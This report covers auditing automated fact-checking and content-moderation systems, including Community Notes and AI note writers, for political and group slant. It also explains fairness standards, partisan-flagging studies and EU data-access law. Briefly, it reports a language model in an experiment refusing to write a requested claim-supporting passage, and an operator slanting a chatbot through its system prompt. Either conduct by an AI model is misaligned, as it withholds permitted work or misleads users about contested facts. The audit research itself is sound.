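# Auditing automated fact-checking and content moderation for political and group slant

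## What automated verdict systems do and where slant can enter

Social media platforms, and the companies that supply software to them, use automated systems to judge what people post. Some rate whether a claim is true, and others decide whether a post breaks a rule, such as a ban on threats or on false voting dates. This report calls both kinds *verdict systems*. A verdict may lead to a label, a removal, a demotion (the platform shows the post to fewer people) or no action. An audit for slant tests whether a system treats comparable content differently according to the political side or social group that the content comes from or concerns. The people who most want to know this usually work outside the company and cannot inspect the system directly.

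### The move away from professional fact-checkers

Until 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, left many judgements of truth in the United States to people. Meta picked out posts for review, and outside news organisations chose which claims to check by their own editorial standards. When they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people, according to PolitiFact, a partner in the programme. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, in which users write short corrections and other users rate them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company was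 suggesting its work with traditional fact-checkers could end.

X, formerly Twitter, has run Community Notes since 2021, and users can also ask its chatbot, Grok, about a post. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes research that found that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though nobody has shown that the chatbot caused the fall.

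Complaints of bias come from many sides. American conservatives accused fact-checkers of it long before Zuckerberg repeated the charge. The digital-rights group EFF cites a warning from GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, that moderation systems can suppress legitimate LGBTQ content. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm-election claims it examined on X, including some promoted by X's owner, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). A missing note could result from slant or from a rule that reduces notes on all heated subjects equally.

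### The kinds of system in use

A classifier is a program that scores a post, usually between 0 and 1, on how strongly it resembles a category such as hate speech. Vendors offer classifiers as a service, including the well-known Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores comments for toxicity. Its last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that the vendor updated the model without version numbers or disclosure, and that the labels behind it reflected one company's definition of a contested concept.

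Large platforms also build their own systems. They began by matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images and terrorist material. In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist posts. A year later, Zuckerberg told US senators that of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content the company removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any human saw it.

A newer method gives a large language model a rule and a post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. The operator can then change what the system forbids by editing the rule, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples. Meta has started testing enforcement tools built on language models while cutting back on outside moderation firms, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

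Chatbots built into a platform give their verdicts as public replies. For example, a user can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get an answer that others can read, without the platform having to remove or label the post.

AI now largely drafts the crowd notes on X. Outside developers have been able to run AI note writers there since September 2025. People and models both write notes, but only people rate them, as Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). X runs the biggest AI writer itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that it produced 52% of the notes shown to users in June 2026. Human raters do catch errors. Columbia Journalism Review found one AI draft that called Donald Trump a "private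 citizen" during his second term, and raters kept it off the site.

What turns ratings into a decision is a *bridging algorithm*, a rule that publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. On X, raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software stores these as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then fits one model to all the ratings, in which the predicted rating by user *u* of note *n* is

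$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall average, $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ measures how well the note does with raters in general. The terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings without left or right labels. If one camp strongly likes a note and the other strongly dislikes it, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for the split and $i_n$ stays low, but $i_n$ rises if both camps like the note, because viewpoint doesn't explain their agreement. The note appears once $i_n$ is high enough.

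This design can leave false claims without a note. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and bots submitted notes, but none of the notes cleared the rating process. The same rule applies to everyone, but if one side makes more of the false claims that split raters, more of its false claims will go without a note.

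The single line creates another problem outside two-party politics. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, warns in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that where ethnicity, religion, language and caste cut across one another, majority groups may agree on a misleading note about a minority and the algorithm may publish it. The Board bases this warning on X's design because Meta gave it no information suggesting that its own design differs.

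### One post, from selection to appeal

A post might pair a shaky video with a caption claiming that poll workers in one county are dumping ballots from neighbourhoods that favour one party.

Before any system can judge the post, something has to select it. X builds feeds of candidate posts for AI writers from users' requests for notes and their questions to Grok. X's own AI writer then uses a model to predict whether a post will ever earn a published note, based on the post's text, its engagement and its author's record. In the largest feed, the model lets through 17.1% of posts. Miller and colleagues built this filter to save raters' time, but it is trained on past outcomes, so it will tend to skip this post if raters have seldom agreed on ballot-fraud stories.

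The choice of which claims to check can introduce slant even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the supporters of two parties each post 1,000 false claims, and the system checks 300 from one party and 100 from the other without a mistake. One party receives three times as many labels, but an auditor who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked for Community Notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked, and found them on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. These figures show that the crowd and the professionals choose different posts to check, but they do not demonstrate political slant.

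Next the system gathers evidence. DiResta's bot, which drafts notes on election rumours, often cannot read a county's own explanation because state and local government sites block automated visitors. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts. If local reporters cover one side's rumours more fully than the other's, the bot will have better evidence against that side's rumours.

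Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much slant introduced at this stage affects the verdict. In the fact-checking pipeline they used, a language model writes an imagined fact-check of the claim, and the software then searches for documents that resemble it. For each of 500 claims, they ran three versions, instructing the model to support the claim, refute it or give a balanced view. The supporting and refuting versions retrieved quite different documents, with an overlap of 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, but the final verdicts stayed fairly stable. This is somewhat reassuring, although every version searched the same fixed collection of text, and a chatbot on the open web has no such shared collection. The model also sometimes refused to write the supporting passage when it treated the claim as false, which was a slant the researchers had not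 asked for.

Scoring comes next, and the score will be less reliable if the caption is in a language for which developers had little training data. EFF cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found persistent inequities in how platforms moderate four such languages. For a group that mostly writes in one of these languages, the system can wrongly flag more posts, miss more abuse against the group, or both.

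Systems turn scores into decisions by applying a threshold, and operators do not always use a single threshold. X's writer applies a more lenient filter to its own drafts when more users have asked for a note. An organised group could therefore make notes on its opponents' posts more likely to pass the filter by filing many requests. X limits this by weighting requests according to how the same user's earlier requests turned out, and human raters still make the final decision.

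The consequences of a verdict may depend on who posted. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, recalls that Meta's old programme forbade fact-checkers to flag false posts by politicians. Under that rule, Meta could have labelled and demoted the ballot story when an ordinary user posted it but left it alone when a senator posted it in the same words.

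Appeals can widen a small gap left by earlier stages, even when reviewers treat every appeal alike. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups. Forty people in the first group appeal and ten in the second, and the platform restores every appealed post. The first group still has 60 wrongful removals, and the second has 90.

### Disparity, slant and manipulation

A *disparity* is any difference in outcomes between groups. *Slant* is a systematic difference in how the system treats comparable content. Either can easily occur without the other, because groups can differ in their *base rate*, the share of their content that is actually false or rule-breaking.

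Suppose a system reviews 1,000 posts from each of two sides, and 100 of side A's posts are false, compared with 50 of side B's. The system catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, whichever side they come from. It flags 98 posts from A (80 rightly, 18 wrongly) and 59 from B (40 rightly, 19 wrongly), a large disparity with no slant in the scoring. If the system instead wrongly flagged 6% of B's acceptable posts, B's total would rise to 97. The totals would look even-handed, but the system would be three times as likely to flag an acceptable post from B as one from A.

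*Manipulation* is a change to the system, or to what an auditor sees of it, that is meant to favour or hide something. Slant can arise without such intent, for example when a team hires annotators who share a blind spot. Manipulation does not always produce measurable slant, since an attempt can fail or affect only a few topics.

Slant can also have different origins, which call for different remedies. It may come from the training data. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, collects reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids sensitive Chinese political topics and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor the war in Ukraine. Asmolov calls the evidence partial, and an outsider cannot tell from a refusal alone whether censored training text or a filter added later caused it. Slant may instead come from the written policy, as with Meta's exemption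 for politicians, and a system that applies such a policy without error will still reproduce its slant.

An operator can also introduce slant through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a language model receives before any user's message. This takes minutes and requires no retraining. The best-known case is the 2025 changes to Grok's prompt. Slant can also come from the web pages a chatbot retrieves. Asmolov describes "War on Fakes", a Russian state-backed project that uses the language of fact-checking to endorse official claims and dismiss rival accounts as manipulation. A chatbot that retrieves its pages and treats them as ordinary fact-checks can repeat their slant without the operator knowing. Switching off web search should remove slant that comes from retrieved pages, but not slant that comes from training.

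### Who looks from outside, and what they can see

A vendor's customers have the most freedom to experiment, because they can submit any text and read the score, thousands of times. But they do not see the training data, and as the history of Perspective shows, they may not learn that the model has changed.

Academics and think tanks do best where a platform publishes its records. X releases notes, ratings and the scoring code, and the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* used seven months of that data. Open data still has gaps. In May 2026 Indicator counted eight AI accounts behind 50.3% of visible notes and described the people running them as hobbyists and researchers. DiResta and two colleagues reported in *Briefing* (2026) that X itself operated the bots behind most published notes, which became clear only in the autumn, after X's Community Notes team published its paper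 and code. In the European Union, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for data that platforms do not publish.

Journalists often collect what public data they can. Before the 2026 midterms, Mantzarlis gathered 6,519 of Meta's notes over a month from a feed that held only the previous 24 hours of notes, and classed 1,669 of them as political. The feed excluded proposed notes that raters did not approve, so it could not show whether raters rejected notes on one party's posts more often than on the other's. Meta's own headline figures are even less detailed. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) divides the company's 50,000 notes by its 1.4 million contributors to get 0.036 notes per contributor, and points out that the figures do not show who writes the notes.

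Civil society groups hear from people whose posts were removed. They learn of cases a platform would not volunteer, but they cannot count the removals that nobody noticed or reported. Regulators can demand internal documents where the law allows it, but they depend on the company to answer completely. The Oversight Board has no such legal power. When Meta asked it in 2025 which countries should not get Community Notes, the company gave it high-level metrics in confidence, and the Board wrote that it could offer no empirical analysis of how the programme had performed.

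## Deciding what would count as slant

A complete list of the flags a system has issued shows which side received more of them, but not whether the system is slanted, because the two sides may have posted different things. Before collecting any data, an auditor has to decide what equal treatment would mean and find a judge of truth whom both sides might accept.

### Why flag counts mislead

If we scale the earlier example up to 10,000 items per group, 1,000 items from A and 500 from B are false. The system still catches 80% of false items and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. It therefore flags 980 items from A (800 false and 180 true) and 590 from B (400 false and 190 true), or 1.66 times as many from A.

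A platform under pressure to even out these totals could catch fewer of A's false items, and anyone who only counted flags would call the result balanced. The 180 wrong flags would remain, so to reach 590 flags the system could catch only 410 of A's 1,000 false items, and its detection rate for A would fall from 80% to 41%.

The same point holds for any numbers. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *D* the *detection rate* (the share of false items that the system flags) and *P* the *false positive rate* (the share of true items that it flags by mistake). The share of the group's items that the system flags is

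$$F = bD + (1-b)P$$

If *D* and *P* are the same for both groups, the difference between their shares is

$$F_A - F_B = (b_A - b_B)(D - P)$$

In the example this is 0.05 × 0.78, or 3.9%, which gives the difference of 390 in 10,000 items. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *D* equals *P*. A system with *D* equal to *P* flags true items as readily as false ones, so it would be useless.

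### Four standards and the complaints they fit

People who accuse a system of slant can mean at least four different things.

| Standard | What it requires | Complaint it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for equivalent content | Two posts that differ only in side or group get the same verdict | The platform removed my post and left up the same thing from my opponents |
| Equal false positive rates | The system wrongly flags the same share of each group's acceptable posts | It silences our legitimate speech |
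| Equal detection rates | The system catches the same share of each group's false or rule-breaking posts | It lets the other side get away with it |
| Equal outcomes | The system flags the same share of each group's posts | Our side gets more flags |

The same-verdict standard comes closest to what slant means, and an auditor can test it without knowing whether any claim is true, as long as the two posts being compared deserve the same verdict. The equal-outcomes standard requires only counts of the system's decisions for each group. The error-rate standards require much more, because the auditor needs correct labels for a large sample of posts, including the posts the system left alone, which include the falsehoods it missed.

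When base rates differ, no system can meet all four unless it is useless or perverse, because equal error rates then produce unequal outcomes. Treating equivalent posts identically can also produce unequal detection. Suppose a system catches 90% of blunt falsehoods and 50% of insinuating ones, whoever posts them. If three-quarters of A's false posts are blunt and a quarter of B's are, it catches 80% of A's and 60% of B's. To equalise those figures, the operator would have to make the system equally good (or equally bad) at catching both kinds, or treat the same sentence differently depending on who wrote it.

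The share of appeals that succeed is another measure. In the worked example, 18% of A's flags are mistakes (180 of 980), compared with 32% of B's (190 of 590). If everyone appealed and reviewers decided every case correctly, each group would win that share of its appeals. B's members could cite their higher success rate as proof of bias against them, and A's members could cite their higher number of flags, even though the error rates are the same for both groups.

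The standard should depend on the alleged harm. GLAAD's warning that moderation suppresses legitimate LGBTQ posts is about false positives. NewsGuard's count of false midterm claims without a note is about detection, and an auditor would need the same figure for each party's false claims to show slant. Equal outcomes is a sensible test when the auditor has good reason to expect equal base rates, such as when the two "groups" are the same thousand posts in two languages. Otherwise, an unequal count is little more than a reason to investigate.

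### Who decides what is false

Detection and false positive rates depend on someone's judgement of which posts are false, usually that of professional fact-checkers. At PolitiFact, editors and reporters agree on one of six ratings, and at Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check, three experts examine the claim before the whole team decides, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025).

Professional fact-checkers mostly agree when they check the same thing. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets under which users had posted links to professional fact-checks. Where a tweet had several links, agreement with the majority verdict averaged 97.9%, higher than among Community Notes contributors who had assessed the same tweet. The professional figure may be too high, since two users can link to the same article, and only 6.3% of the tweets had more than one link. The overlap between organisations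 is also small. *Lost in translation* (2023) estimates that 11.7% of fact-checks cover a claim that somebody had already checked, though the share ranges from about 7% to 32% depending on how similar two claims must be to count as the same.

Fact-checkers agree far less about what deserves checking. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a comparison of nine sources in which all nine agreed on only one of 880 sentences as worth checking, and seven agreed on twelve. An audit that takes its labels from a fact-checker's archive can test whether a system catches the falsehoods in that archive, but it can't measure what share of each side's posts is false, because the fact-checkers chose which claims to check.

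The archive's tone doesn't show whether the fact-checkers are biased either. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) found that three American fact-checkers were more negative towards Republicans than towards Democrats, by a factor of about four at PolitiFact, six at Check Your Fact and seven at Snopes. But neutral fact-checkers would also have been more negative towards Republicans if Republicans had made more false claims in those years. This is the base-rate problem again, applied to fact-checkers. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) calls it an open question whether such asymmetries come from biased selection or from the supply of misinformation.

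Using politically balanced panels of ordinary people is one way to avoid the charge that fact-checkers lean left. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites earlier research in which a small balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. Panels are less useful for deciding what a platform should do about a post. Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) asked a balanced panel whether platforms should label, demote or remove each of 368 news articles, and the panel disagreed on many of them. Some of that disagreement is not about facts. Appel, Pan and Roberts showed people false headlines that favoured their own party or the other one, and found strong evidence that Democrats and Republicans differ over whether misinformation should be removed at all. A balanced panel may therefore be a poor judge of whether a post breaks the rules, even if it judges truth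 well.

Cross-partisan agreement among raters, as in Community Notes, covers far more posts than any panel could, but it usually produces no verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined the notes proposed on X up to March 2025 that called a post misleading. Raters approved 12% and rejected 3%, and the other 85% stayed undecided. Notes on heated subjects won approval less often. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election notes were approved, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, recounts that people wrote fifty notes against one of the rumours about the Los Angeles mayoral count, and X showed none of them. A published note is therefore fair evidence that a post was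 misleading. But an auditor who counted every post without a note as true would get both error rates wrong, because the lack of a note is hardly evidence that a post was true.

### Suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, shows what an auditor can learn by using more than one judge of truth. The researchers studied Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. They identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what each account had shared in the month before the election and checked the accounts again nine months later. Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group, 4.4 times the Biden group's rate of 4.5%.

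To see whether the two groups had behaved alike, the team asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news outlets. A politically balanced, nationally representative sample of 970 laypeople also rated them, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* On either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It still shared far more of them when the researchers used only the Republican laypeople's ratings. Seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality content.

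Using Republican raters is a good answer to the most common objection, that "misinformation" is whatever liberals dislike. According to MIT Sloan, David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that even a wholly neutral policy against low-quality information would sanction conservatives more. The study used real accounts, but it shows only that neutral enforcement could have produced the gap, and the researchers say they cannot rule out bias.

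The study also leaves open why Twitter suspended these particular people. The ratings apply to whole websites, not individual posts, and accounts can break rules that have nothing to do with news links. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, well within the nine months, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts affiliated with the QAnon conspiracy movement. These accounts disproportionately shared content from right-wing accounts. The engineering professor David Broniatowski mentions this purge in one of the fourteen scholars' replies collected in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025). Some of the suspended Trump supporters may have lost their accounts in the purge. To decide whether that was slant, one would have to look at how Twitter treated comparable movements on the left, which a count of links to bad websites can't show.

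### Republican and Democratic posts in Community Notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied individual posts and relied on X's raters to judge them. They took 218,382 English-language notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024, that flagged a post as misleading, and inferred the party of each post's author. Two methods used the accounts the author followed. When those methods disagreed, or one produced no result, the researchers used a language model to infer party from the author's 500 most recent tweets. They kept only authors on whom at least two methods agreed.

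Of the proposed notes, 60% concerned posts by Republicans and 40% posts by Democrats. The gap was wider among the 19,569 notes that the bridging algorithm rated helpful. Of these, 13,658 were on Republican posts and 5,911 on Democratic ones, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio would have been 1.7 or 2.1 if the researchers had used just one of the follower-based methods. The size of the gap therefore depends quite a lot on how researchers identify a Republican, but Republican posts had more notes rated helpful in each case.

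The figure of 2.3 is the product of two smaller ratios. Writers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic posts, and those notes earned helpful status about 1.5 times as often (10.41% compared with 6.78%). After the researchers accounted for the topic and for the author's verification, follower count and number of tweets, a note on a Republican's post still had 63% higher odds of approval.

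Republicans could also receive more notes because they post more. To check, the researchers drew 474,394 English tweets containing the word "the", from 2014 to 2024, and classified their authors by party. The Republican share had grown considerably since Musk's takeover, but Democrats still posted more. This rules out a difference in volume as the explanation, though the researchers describe it more broadly as ruling out a base-rate artefact. They had no measure of how often each party's posts are false apart from the notes themselves, so their conclusion that Republicans share more misleading posts is only as reliable as the process that produces the notes.

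Critics have attacked that process at several points. An opinion piece, Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often*, objects that the figures show who gets caught, not who misleads. It offers no data and misdescribes the study, which did not count requests. Still, volunteers choose which posts to write about, just as people who ask Grok or Perplexity about a post choose what those chatbots judge. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, tried to separate this choice from the quality of the posts. They took 98,685 English posts for which at least five users had requested a note and had GPT-4.1 estimate how misleading each one was. With this estimate and other features of the post and author held equal, a post by an author at the Republican end of their scale had 11.4% higher odds of receiving a note than one by an author at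 the Democratic end.

That is some evidence of a selection effect, and it looks small beside a 60–40 split. But this estimate may be too low, because one of the features held equal was how much the author followed politicians and organisations that PolitiFact had rated false. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that conservatives follow such accounts more, so the adjustment may remove part of the partisan difference. The people who request notes disproportionately target Democratic posts, according to research summarised in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*.

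Deleted posts could also distort the count. By the time Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected their data, 33.4% of posts with a helpful note had disappeared, compared with 15.1% of other posts with proposed notes. They found a similar partisan gap among the surviving posts, but warn that left-leaning users may delete more readily once a note appears. Deletion rates would have to differ greatly between the parties to explain the whole gap. If a third of noted posts were also missing from Renault and colleagues' data, the parties would have started with equal numbers of noted posts only if Democrats had deleted about 60% of theirs and Republicans about 7%.

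The raters are volunteers, and X publishes nothing about their politics. If Democrats dominated the programme and flagged Republican posts on thin grounds, the algorithm should have rejected many of their notes for lack of support from the other camp. Notes on Republican posts would then have a lower approval rate than notes on Democratic posts, but they have a higher one. This is the authors' main reply, and it is a strong one against the charge of one-sided flagging. It is also unclear whether the pool leans left. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, another of the scholars who replied to Jackson, suspects that notes could favour right-wing views because right-wing users engage more with political content on X, but he has not tested this.

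The reply depends on the algorithm reliably picking out good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater was honest and ratings were as sparse as they are on X, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under all the conditions they tried. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The simulations used two camps of equal size, so they don't show that either party suffers more from the errors. But the results do make a note's "helpful" status weaker evidence that a post was misleading than Renault and colleagues assume.

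Even a perfect bridging algorithm would not remove a bias that both camps share. If left-wing and right-wing raters make the same mistake, the rating model counts their agreement as evidence that the note is helpful. Such a shared bias could easily concern trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and added a second dimension of disagreement, separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in bodies such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding this dimension improved the prediction of unseen ratings by 6%, while a third added almost nothing. Notes on COVID and Ukraine had the most extreme scores on the second dimension. Health is also the topic on which Republicans' share of the noted posts was highest in the 2025 study, at 81.9%.

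Raters who distrust institutions have some influence under the present rule. Among heavily rated notes that barely split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over trust in institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. So a health note that sceptics dislike usually fails if enough sceptics rate it to pull its score down. Nobody outside X can tell whether enough do, and a small minority of raters submits most of the ratings.

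The laypeople in the suspension study were a national sample, not volunteers in a fact-checking programme, and the Republicans among them also gave low marks to the sites that Trump supporters shared more. This makes it less likely that a bias peculiar to Community Notes raters explains the whole gap. But the laypeople were rating websites, and a site's reputation can't show whether a particular post deserved its note.

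## Obtaining data and access, in the EU and elsewhere

To measure a verdict system's error rates, an auditor needs records of both the posts it flagged and the posts it left alone, and usually only the platform has both. Anyone can collect some of the evidence without the platform's help, but getting the rest requires the company's consent or a law that compels it to share. The European Union has such a law. However, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reported from a conference on search engines that regulators had not approved a single request for non-public data under the law by mid-September 2026.

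### Evidence that needs no legal request

*Scraping* means using a program to collect pages in bulk from a platform's website or app. These pages show posts, labels and, on X, published notes. Removed posts disappear, so a scraper has to save posts early and check later which are missing, much as Mosleh and colleagues did with Twitter accounts. Scraping often can't distinguish posts the platform removed from posts their authors deleted, and it reveals no scores and few demotions.

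Some platforms also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program request data directly. Researchers used to rely heavily on APIs. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X still sells access, at $5,000 a month or more for its "Pro" tier.

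Auditors can use a moderation vendor's API to run controlled experiments on any text they choose. But each platform sets its own threshold and may use a different version of the model, so a slanted score doesn't establish that any platform's decisions are slanted. Vendors can also withdraw the service, as Google is doing with Perspective.

An auditor can create and control *test accounts* to see how a platform treats users with chosen characteristics. For example, one account could follow only left-wing politicians and another only right-wing ones, before both post the same sentence. This tests the system that the public uses, including its thresholds and penalties. But new accounts have no history, so a platform may treat both more harshly than established users. Platforms generally forbid fake accounts, so an auditor who runs many is likely to lose them. Testing with a false claim, such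 as one about voting, also spreads that claim.

In *data donation*, users voluntarily give researchers their own platform data, for example by downloading their records and passing them on, or by installing a browser extension that saves what they see. Donated records can include data that researchers can't get by scraping, such as removal notices and the results of appeals. But donors choose themselves, so if people who feel censored are keener to take part, and one side feels censored more than the other, the sample will exaggerate that side's share of wrongful removals. Boutopoulou adds that donation is still fragmented and mostly retrospective, which makes it poorly suited to following a system while it changes.

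### Public data under Article 40(12)

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content. It places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which the European Commission designates when they reach about 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires the designated companies to give data to researchers. Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, covers data that is publicly visible on the service.

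Researchers apply directly to the company. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what the project needs. They don't need a university post, so a campaign group or a freelance journalist can qualify. The company must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. A slant auditor gets roughly the same data as scraping would provide, with less work and a firmer legal footing.

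The research must also help people detect or understand a *systemic risk* in the EU. Under the law, these risks include negative effects on freedom of expression, non-discrimination, civic discourse and elections. Researchers can therefore cite free expression or elections to justify an audit for political slant, and non-discrimination to justify an audit for slant against a minority. It would be harder to justify a study of how Facebook treats Republicans and Democrats in Ohio, because researchers would have to explain how it helps people understand risks in the EU.

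X interpreted this test so narrowly that few projects could pass it. It wanted research to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU, and to examine the platform's design rather than what people did with it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the Commission rejected both demands. Researchers may study content and behaviour, include other countries where the comparison helps, and may themselves live outside the EU.

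The Commission set out this reasoning in its decision of 5 December 2025 to fine X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Two of the three breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The third concerned research access and accounted for €40 million of the fine. For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%, and it told the Commission that three employees assessed requests part-time. Successful applicants received the same access that any customer could buy with the Pro tier.

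In practice, the decision helps auditors most with scraping. X's terms of service prohibited it, and the Commission held that such a ban directly contradicts Article 40(12) when applied to researchers who meet the conditions. On this reading, those researchers do not have to ask X first. X may still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher would then have to show that they qualify.

X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing its data access, and it is also fighting the decision in court. On 16 February 2026 X.AI Holdings, one of the companies that the Commission held liable for X's conduct, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (EUR-Lex, 2026), the notice of case T-120/26, lists eight pleas. In the first three, the company denies that it is liable for X's conduct. In the fourth it alleges unfair procedure, including reliance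 on evidence that it never saw, and in the fifth and sixth it disputes the findings on checkmarks and advertising. In the seventh it argues that the Commission read into Article 40(12) duties about the scope and manner of access that the text does not contain. In the eighth it challenges the fine. If the company wins on the seventh plea, researchers could lose their protection for scraping, but a win on liability or procedure could annul the decision without settling what Article 40(12) means.

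In Germany, researchers have also enforced the duty themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, applied to X in November 2025 for data on the coming Hungarian election, and X refused. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to provide the data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), whose organisations brought the case, write that the court treated access as a right of researchers and its denial as a civil wrong. That allowed the group to sue in Germany instead of Ireland, where X has its EU base and litigation is expensive. The court also rejected X's argument that an "activist organization" could not count as a researcher.

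Other German courts are free to disagree. They also typically expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two of learning of the problem. The same group lost an earlier case because the judges thought it had waited too long to sue.

Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). This is not a ruling, and the companies can respond or offer binding changes. In May 2026, the only outcomes the Commission listed for its enforcement on public data were the fine on X and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

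Researchers report the outcomes of their own data access applications to a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. In those reports, X rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns. Approval rates would therefore not have identified TikTok as a problem, but an approved researcher may still receive incomplete data, which is a reason to check any official interface against another source.

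### Non-public data under Article 40(4)

Classifier scores, thresholds and archives of removed posts are not public, so researchers must request them under Article 40(4). The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which demands the data on the researcher's behalf. This has been possible since 29 October 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) came into force and set the procedure.

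Applicants must meet more conditions than for public data. They must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Research organisations can include civil society groups that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. An unaffiliated journalist would not qualify. If a regulator grants an application, the applicant becomes a *vetted researcher* for that project only.

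Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* advises applicants to first establish that public data would not answer their question. They then apply through an online portal, separately for each platform, so an auditor who wants to compare slant on Facebook, TikTok and X has to apply three times. Researchers may send the application to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. This is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

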